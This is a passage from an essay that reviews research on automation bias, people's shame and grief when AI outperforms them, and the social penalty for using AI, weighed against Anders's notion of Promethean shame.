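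The same article contains the best evidence for shame. Dora Woodruff, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American about a young colleague who had confessed to feeling completely useless, which is a painful judgment about oneself. If the colleague would still feel useless with a guaranteed salary for life, the trouble is not only about jobs. But people also feel useless after they retire, even when no machine is involved.

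### Grief in public

Senior mathematicians are upset too, though their jobs are secure. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said after OpenAI's October release that he had cried and woken his daughter. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) wanted to know whether such mathematicians had bruised egos or felt something stranger, so he called Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who had also cried.

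Strogatz talked about a letter in which Archimedes told a colleague that others would later find theorems he had missed. Strogatz felt as if the letter were addressed to people like him, and he was mourning a conversation that had lasted more than two thousand years. Thompson accepts that some mathematicians are also crying over lost status and wasted years. But Strogatz's sorrow is about something outside himself. He could feel it and still rightly think himself an excellent mathematician.

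Grieving people often look for company, and these people have found it. They have written essays and given interviews, and according to DeepTech, more than 7,200 mathematicians signed a declaration criticising how AI companies treat their subject. T., by contrast, stood in front of the machines and said nothing. The comparison is not quite fair to Anders, because anyone too ashamed to speak would not appear in the essays and interviews. But an anonymous survey, in which they could have written whatever they liked, should have reached some of those people.

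In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard sorts his colleagues by the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. One doctoral student was stuck on a step in a proof, saw ChatGPT find it at the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. Buzzard wakes up excited about the future of mathematics. A month earlier, he had announced on the same blog that Anthropic had beaten him to a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project of his own. He was outdone publicly, and it did not seem to shame him. Anders could say that the excitement disguised his shame, but he would need some other reason to think so.

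How people feel when a machine outdoes them in mathematics may depend on what they wanted from it. In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, A.T. (2026), an undergraduate in Britain, argues that ego and beauty had been intertwined in mathematics for centuries and that AI is separating them. For Hampshire (2026), who hoped to become a mathematician and wrote *The Dark Night of Mathematics* that July, the result was "a profound spiritual crisis". The amateur shoubidouwah (2026), who wrote *A Second-Rate Mind's Apology*, had never expected to discover anything first. On the day the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved, he happily opened a topology textbook that had been too hard for him a few weeks before.

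Promethean shame, in Anders's sense, is shame at not being a machine, and hardly any of these mathematicians write as if they feel it. Someone whose pride rests on being first may be crushed when a machine gets there before her, but losing to a human rival would crush her too, so hurt pride alone doesn't show this kind of shame.

### Feeling cleverer than one is

People who work with a machine, rather than compete against it, may think too highly of what they have done.

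In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use an AI to solve 20 logical problems from the American law school admission test. They answered about 3 more correctly than people normally do without help, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. A second experiment with 452 people gave similar results.

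Using a chatbot seems at first to be the opposite of working on Anders's assembly line, where the worker notices himself only when he fails to keep up. A chatbot user may not notice her failure at all. The answer is well written, she agrees with it, and it feels like something she worked out herself. If she doesn't know she has made a mistake, she won't feel ashamed of it.

But the participants were estimating a score they had earned with the AI's help. A high estimate may reflect trust in the AI more than pride in themselves, and someone could guess 17 while thinking she had contributed nothing. To separate the two, the researchers would have to ask participants how many problems they thought they could solve *without* the AI. Participants who raised that estimate after using the AI would be taking credit for its ability, while those who lowered it might be starting to feel the shame Anders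 described.

### Hiding the machine's help

People hide their use of AI at work. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people for *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025). In the first, some participants imagined doing their job with an AI tool and others with an ordinary software tool. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell their manager about the tool.

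The second experiment supported this expectation. Participants read descriptions of employees and rated those who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had similar help from another source, or no help. In the third, people acting as managers chose whom to hire for a task. Those who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while those who used it often preferred candidates who did. The last experiment showed that AI users were penalized mainly because they seemed lazy, and that the penalty could disappear when AI was clearly useful for the job.

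Hiding was one of the four signs of the shame Anders described, but an employee who hides her use of a chatbot may only be protecting her reputation. She is being prudent if she would happily mention it to a friend at another firm, and she is embarrassed if she is merely uncomfortable when a colleague sees her screen. If she privately agrees that a competent person would have done the work alone, she may be ashamed.

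An accountant or copywriter who is ashamed of having needed a machine still feels that shame before other people. She judges herself by a human standard, since she thinks someone good at the job should do it unaided. The worker Anders describes, by contrast, is ashamed that he is not more like a machine.

In *AI Could Have Written This*, Sarkar (2025) considers the people who do the shaming. He distinguishes cases by whether the person used AI and whether the criticism targets the person or the work. For example, a critic can blame a bad report on AI, or accuse its author of using AI without knowing whether she did. His title is an example of a slur that insults a writer by comparing her unaided work to a machine's.

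Sarkar thinks the usual complaints about AI, such as its errors and its effect on jobs, may be valid but hide a deeper motive, which is professionals' fear of losing status to other people. Professionals have a valuable and exclusive position, and AI lets people without their education do similar work. On this view, professionals keep those people out by shaming them.

Sarkar argues his case without measuring anyone's motives. He also says that the people doing the shaming may not know why they do it, which raises the same difficulty as Anders's hidden shame. Researchers could at least test his theory by giving professionals the same AI-assisted report and changing only what they know about the author. If Sarkar is right, they should judge an outsider more harshly than a colleague with the right degree. The hiring experiment does little to test this, since managers who don't use AI may distrust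 it simply because they don't know it well.

Whatever the motive, using "AI could have written this" as an insult shows that people don't think machine-made prose is better than their own. A novelist who hears that her dialogue reads like a machine's will probably rewrite it. For arithmetic, people do use the comparison as praise, and an accountant may be flattered to hear that he adds up like a machine.

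## How often people follow a machine into error

People who look down on machine-made prose may still follow a machine's instructions. Anders's argument requires this, because he took people's readiness to hand over decisions as a sign of their shame. Behavior is much easier to test than shame, because an experimenter can give people advice from a machine, make some of it wrong, and count how often they follow it.

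### Missing things and obeying mistakes

Suppose a pharmacist uses software that checks prescriptions. It shows no alert for two drugs that are dangerous together, and she dispenses them without checking the combination herself. Researchers call this an omission error, because she missed a problem that the machine failed to flag. Later, the software recommends halving a child's dose. She does so even though the child's weight, printed on the prescription, shows that the full dose is right. This is a commission error, because she followed a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

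To find out how many such errors the software causes, an experimenter also needs pharmacists who work without it. Suppose 30 out of 100 pharmacists give the wrong dose after seeing the wrong recommendation. If 20 out of another 100 get it wrong without the software, the recommendation accounts for about 10 of the 30 errors. Comparing wrong advice with right advice also exaggerates the harm, because right advice prevents mistakes that people would have made alone. Some of the best-known experiments make only that comparison.

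### Cockpits and mammograms

In the classic experiment, reported in Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended actions. Those with the computer knew that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right. When it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

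In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed later research, much of it on software that advises doctors. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they found that wrong advice led to commission errors, and that it mattered how the software presented the advice and how much effort users put into checking it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) quotes a pooled estimate from a few medical experiments, in which wrong advice made an incorrect judgment 26 per cent more likely. That is a relative increase, so clinicians who would have got 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong.

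Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported a far larger effect in 2023. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they overstate how much accuracy the radiologists lost by having suggestions. But very experienced radiologists are unlikely to have misread more than half of those mammograms unaided.

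### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Chatbots let researchers run the same kind of test on ordinary reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

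In the first experiment, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on the screen. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When it gave them the wrong answer, they followed it 80 per cent of the time.

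Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without it. Those working alone got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong. If the people who consulted ChatGPT were about as good at puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers caused about 27 extra mistakes per 100 consultations. That estimate is rough, since people who enjoy thinking hard consulted it less.

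In a third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. For each correct answer, about half the participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. This group also learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone solved one puzzle without ChatGPT, for comparison.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
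|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

People who consulted ChatGPT with money at stake and feedback after each answer rejected 42 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for those given neither. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the rewards and feedback helped people just as much when they worked alone. Wrong advice still left the rewarded group 19 points below its unaided score, and the unrewarded group 12 points below. That difference may be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that the rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. Shaw and Nave also can't say whether the money or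 the feedback made people more careful, because the same participants received both.

Time pressure made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 485 people, those who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, and those with unlimited time followed 75 per cent. Among people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, those with the time limit more often replaced it with another wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* also finds the evidence on time pressure inconclusive.

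### Doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

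Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received clean ones. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without it.

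A Spanish experiment dealt with this problem. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant generated suggestions during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only about half, chosen at random. The researchers didn't need to plant errors because the assistant made enough on its own.

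When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56 per cent of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 39 per cent of the time if not. So most of the apparent obedience was the doctor and the assistant independently making the same mistake. The 17-point difference may be a real effect, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included a correct diagnosis among their final three in 75 per cent of consultations when they saw its suggestions and 62 per cent when they didn't. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

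The Spanish result is a reason to be cautious about studies that lack such a check. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for example, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the software's suggested diagnosis was correct and 40 per cent when it was wrong. Some of that gap may exist because children who are hard for software to diagnose are also hard for clinicians to diagnose.

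Recording each doctor's answer before any advice appears is another way to tell whether the doctor followed a machine's error or made the same mistake independently. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI assistant's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Again, the errors were the assistant's own. In 48 cases, the doctor was initially right and the assistant was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of those cases, about a third.

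Nearly all of those 17 doctors thought that the assistant's sources supported its wrong answer. Of the 23 doctors who judged that at least one cited source did so, 15 gave up the right answer, compared with only 2 of the 25 who saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive-looking sources at random, so doctors who were already wavering may have read them more generously. Still, the doctors were plainly not accepting whatever the machine produced.

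### Where people hold out

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check anything. Three of the nine found the bias among experts doing realistic work, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

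Expertise does not reliably protect people, as the radiologists show, but some specialists are hard to sway. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that participants in its own pilot, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they said they trusted them less than the right ones. It contrasts them with the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, who relied little on AI advice in general, and less on wrong advice than on right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes what appears to be the same study and reports that wrong advice still pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

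Experiments on public officials, judges and military tasks do not show general obedience to machines either. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's, though they may have followed bad advice from either.

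In Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly determined whether a judge saw a program's risk score before setting a real defendant's release terms. They reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that seeing the score seemed to make little difference overall to the judge's decisions.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment on military decisions in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results are weaker evidence about trained officers.

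Some doctors make the opposite mistake and underuse the machine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 diagnosed well by itself, yet doctors with access to it did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. They must have left a good deal of useful advice unused, either by rejecting it or by never asking for it. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or a related bias, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to adopt AI.

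### Warnings and explanations

In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, telling people that the AI made mistakes hardly reduced how often they followed it into error. People classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for the images in which 60 per cent of the cells were dark. People working alone misclassified 4 per cent of these images, while people with the AI misclassified 35 per cent. With a warning, the figure was 32 per cent.

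The warning made more difference after the researchers took the AI away and everybody classified images alone. People who had used the AI without a warning still got 24 per cent of the same type of image wrong, compared with 15 per cent for those who had been warned and 6 per cent for those who had never had the AI. Some participants had evidently learned the machine's mistake and kept making it on their own. The experiment clearly shows that people will follow a machine even in a task they can do well without it.

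Explaining an AI's answers does not always keep people from following its mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations can even increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. For example, an accountant can easily check a program's claim that the total on invoice 212 is wrong. An explanation that mentions only an "unusual pattern of spending" sounds thoughtful but gives her nothing to look up.

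The sources in the dermatology experiment were an explanation of this kind. Sources that looked relevant made doctors more likely to accept the assistant's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors who started with a wrong answer switched to the assistant's right one 77 per cent of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent of the time when they did not.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which at least makes them form an opinion. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce overreliance. But the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, and they still abandoned a third of their right answers when the assistant was wrong.

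People also come up with their own remedies. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) opened a new chat when the AI went off track, had it work in small steps they could test, and edited its plans before it wrote any code. Nobody has measured how well these habits work, but like the good explanations, they make the next mistake easier to find.

### Mistakes in ordinary use

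Real patients have suffered from errors like these. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of machines that read electrocardiograms and wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Somebody caught the mistake in the other three quarters, a better record than the puzzle-solvers had.

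Another trial in real clinics found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with physicians who did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the notes should have looked different if physicians had been pasting in PreA's assessments. This test could still have missed a few copied errors.

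The largest study of ordinary use comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might give a user false beliefs, make her moral judgments for her, or take over actions that ought to express her own values. In severe cases of the last kind, a user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

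Severe cases were rare. The Decoder reported them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, with milder forms in roughly 1 in 50 to 70. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say next to a romantic partner and sent the messages it wrote.

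Sharma and colleagues also searched for what they call authority projection, which is closer to what Anders described than anything in the experiments. In a moderate case, a user regularly puts Claude's judgment above her own, with phrases such as "you know better than me", and in a severe case she submits to it completely. Some users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions and described themselves as useless without it. These users appear to treat a machine as the farmhand treated his lord.

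Few users treat Claude as their master. Sharma and colleagues took 539 conversations that a classifier had flagged as showing a user treating Claude as an authority, and sorted them by the role the user gave it. The most common role was expert or mentor, which is how people treat a good doctor. In the next most common group, the user was the master and Claude the servant, and the classifier had flagged these conversations by mistake. Conversations in which Claude was the master or owner were less common than either, and some of those were role play.

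The study has other limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A language model did the rating, and over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Because severe cases are rarer than one in a thousand, a small share of mistaken ratings could change the figures considerably. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually could not tell what a user did afterwards. They also had no comparison group, so the study does not show whether a woman who asks Claude if her boyfriend is a narcissist would have believed her sister just as readily.

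Because of this, most of the rates concern what *could* go wrong. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it immediately, blaming themselves and writing things like "it wasn't me". If this was shame, it was about having handed over the decision, and they felt it only afterwards.

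Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Such conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed.

### Good policies and bad answers

No single percentage could describe how often people follow machines into error. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points in Shaw and Nave's laboratory, and by about 31 on the hardest images for the simulated AI, compared with people without the machine. It may not have lowered accuracy at all in the Spanish consultations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

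The experiments also contain far more errors than most people would put up with. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong in the puzzle experiments, as were half of the recommendations given to one group of doctors in Pakistan and 30 per cent of the later suggestions about mammograms. Experimenters need that many because they would otherwise have to test thousands of people to see a few mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology without added errors, in which pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent.

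People can benefit from a machine's advice even when it is wrong more often than right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with ChatGPT solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, while people working alone solved 45.8 per cent. At those rates, the two groups would have done equally well if ChatGPT had been right only 36 per cent of the time. It was right about half the time, so the people using it did better overall.

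The dermatologists would have done better if they had followed the assistant more often. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent alone to 82.6 per cent with its help. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the assistant itself was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so a doctor who copied its every answer would have beaten the average colleague. The doctors gave up 17 right answers because of wrong advice, but they also rejected right advice in 61 cases where their own answer was wrong, so counting only the 17 would miss the larger loss.

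Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer of "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem has less of an excuse than the dermatologists, who had no quick test for a rare skin disease. It takes a few seconds to work out that if the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the problem.

Counting wrong answers can also miss people who would rather not have answered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. An experiment that demands an answer to every question can't detect this effect. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* found that multiple-choice survey questions did not reveal students' loss of judgment, which the students described only when they could use their own words. Shaw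 and Nave measured their participants' intelligence, confidence and trust in AI, but did not ask whether they felt ashamed.

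## Why people follow machines

A pharmacist might halve a child's dose on her software's recommendation for several reasons. She may feel that her own judgment is worth little compared with a computer's, as Anders would expect. But she may also be rushed, with nine people in the queue, or trust the software because it has been right every day for a year. Her employer may require a written explanation whenever she overrides it. Or the recommendation may sound like an expert's advice.

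Any of these would produce automation bias, so people's errors with machines don't support Anders by themselves. The errors would support him only if they varied in a way that felt inferiority predicts and the other explanations don't.

| Explanation | People should follow more when | People should follow less when |
|---|---|---|
| Felt inferiority | The machine has made them feel small | Something restores their sense of their own worth |
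| Saved effort | They are busy or tired | Checking is easy, or somebody pays for it |
| Reasonable belief | The machine has a better record than they do | They see it fail |
| Blame and rules | Overriding it could get them into trouble | Following it could get them into trouble |
| Confident wording | The answer sounds fluent and sure | The same answer sounds hesitant |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. The effect of felt inferiority can be separated from the others only by comparing people who have the same machine, workload and boss, and differ only in how inferior they feel. A reasonable belief that the machine is more accurate is the hardest explanation to rule out, because people who feel inferior to a machine usually believe this too.

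### Trust and self-confidence

In an early study, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Operators generally used the automatic controllers when they trusted the controllers more than themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more.

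On this account, people decide whether to hand over control by comparing themselves with the machine, so low self-confidence alone does not make them do it. An operator who rates the controller at 9 out of 10 and herself at 8 would leave it on, although she thinks highly of herself. Another who rates the controller at 3 and himself at 4 would take over, although he thinks he is bad at the job. Somebody who simply felt inferior might have left even the poor controller running. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports two experiments with a similar simulation, in which operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

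*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in office work. The study collected 936 examples of how 319 people used generative AI at work, and in 59 per cent of them the worker reported having thought critically. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30 per cent higher. For a worker with a 60 per cent chance of thinking critically, one more point of confidence in the AI would correspond to a chance of about 43 per cent, and one more point of self-confidence to about 66 per cent.

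These are correlations between people's ratings of themselves. Easy tasks could explain part of the pattern, since people trust AI with them and see little in them to think about. Someone can also think critically and still defer, by checking an answer carefully and then accepting it.

The workers gave varied explanations. Trust in or reliance on the AI came up in 83 of the 319 responses, the triviality of the task in 55 and lack of time in 44. The survey comes closest to Anders's idea of Promethean shame with workers who doubted they could do the task alone, such as one who used AI to write legal letters. Lee and colleagues report that this self-doubt led these workers to accept the output by default.

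*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of self-confidence from that of the machine's record. In the study, 121 people read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. They answered on a slider from −100 to 100, with distance from zero measuring their confidence. They then saw a prediction from an AI whose stated accuracy was randomly set at either 51 or 80 per cent. The table shows the percentage of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's prediction.

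| Participant's confidence | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0 | 29.8 |
| Low | 39.8 | 44.9 |

When people were confident, they switched nearly twice as often if the machine's stated record was better. When they were unsure, the record made little difference, and the small gap could be chance. Unsure people often followed a machine that was hardly better than a coin toss, which Anders might take as support for his view, but the guesses they gave up were hardly better either. The slider also exaggerates the contrast between confident and unsure people. Someone who starts at 5 needs only a slight nudge to cross zero, while someone who starts at 80 has to change her mind almost completely, even if the machine impresses them both equally.

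Takayanagi and colleagues calculate that shaping people's confidence could improve results by nearly 50 per cent, but they did not test this. They compared decisions that people already felt sure or unsure about. When the AI was right, for example, unsure people switched to its prediction 41.2 per cent of the time and confident people 27.9 per cent. Making a confident person doubt herself might have a different effect.

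### Doubting an answer and doubting oneself

In these studies, low self-confidence is a belief about one task. It becomes shame only if the person sees her failure at the task as a defect in herself. Someone who doubts her prediction about a share price may know a great deal about shares, including how unpredictable they are over three days. The worker who could not write a legal letter had perhaps never studied law, and people are rarely ashamed of lacking the skills of a profession they never entered.

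Using AI seems to make people surer of themselves, whereas Anders's account implies that a very assured machine should make them feel smaller. Shaw and Nave found that consulting the chatbot made their puzzle-solvers more confident, even when its answers were wrong. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied more on an AI's advice gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI, however confident they had been at the start. The randomised experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's level of confidence and could stay there after the AI was gone.

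Anders could reply that these people had already sided with the machine and were enjoying its confidence as their own. The assembly-line worker in his example also stops noticing himself while the work goes well. But if so, people feel no shame when they follow the machine, and Anders would need evidence that an earlier shame had led them to side with it.

People report feeling worse about themselves after relying on AI for some time. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots described feeling inadequate, and some felt like impostors. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that people who kept asking an AI companion to interpret their feelings sometimes expressed doubt about their own judgment in the same conversations. Neither study can show whether the doubt or the reliance came first.

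A student programmer in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* said in a focus group, "shame I have to rely on it [AI] rather than my own knowledge." The researchers interpret this as a confession of shame, but it could equally be short for "it's a shame", the idiom that Anders misread at the dying man's bedside. Either way, the student is unhappy about having relied on the machine, but that doesn't mean the student relied on it out of shame.

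No known experiment has made people feel inferior to a machine, or ashamed before it, and then measured how often they followed one. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give everybody a difficult test and arrange for half of them to lose to a machine and half to lose to a person by the same margin. Everybody would then do a new task with advice from a second program that they knew was right 70 per cent of the time, and report how accurate they thought the advice was and how ashamed they felt. The results would support Anders's explanation if those who lost to the machine felt more ashamed and followed more of the advice, but rated it no more accurate. Until somebody runs such an experiment, automation bias does not favour his explanation over the others, some of which already have experimental support.

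### Being seen to rely on AI

Two experiments came close to manipulating shame, though it was shame in front of other people. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's opinion would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. Some freelancers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's.

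Freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases when this stayed private and 26.2 per cent when it did not. Appearing independent lowered their accuracy from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Telling them that the evaluator knew they all had good records made no difference.

Afterwards, Almog let them choose which quality their public feedback would mention. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. They were right to worry about their image, because when freelancers later rated one another, three extra switches to the AI's answer counted against a person slightly more than one wrong answer did.

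Much of this could be prudence, since a better-paid job was at stake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) removed that motive. The 220 participants earned a bonus only for accuracy, and everyone had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won it. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. Nothing depended on the comparison, but this group used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They were also 55 per cent more likely to say the coming call made them uncomfortable.

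The discomfort was probably closer to embarrassment than to shame, and it made people defer less. These participants wanted others to think they trusted their own judgment, whereas someone who had adopted the machine's standard should have been proud of agreeing with it. But participants who switched to the AI's answer also revealed that their first answer had been different, and perhaps wrong. Almog had no comparison group that received recommendations from a person, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

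### Effort and tone

The evidence on effort is mixed. Rewards and feedback made Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers reject more of the AI's wrong answers, as the saved-effort explanation predicts, but a tight time limit did not make them accept more. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, which fits the reasonable-belief explanation. So were people who disliked thinking hard, which fits the saved-effort explanation, and people who did worse on a reasoning test. Weak reasoners may have had good reason to follow the AI, because they would have got more of the puzzles wrong alone. They may also have felt inferior, but Shaw and Nave did not measure that.

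The wording of a machine's answers also affects how often people follow them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The wording didn't change the participants' own abilities, so an explanation based on felt inferiority could accommodate the result only by adding that a hesitant machine is less humiliating.

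*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional. People slip into it when a program doesn't reliably indicate how uncertain its answers are, or when its design makes accepting an answer easier than questioning it. Much of what experimenters call automation bias may be closer to failing to notice a warning than to deciding to defer. Anders's officials, by contrast, decided to consult the computer and thought it was conscientious to do so.

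### Who gets the blame

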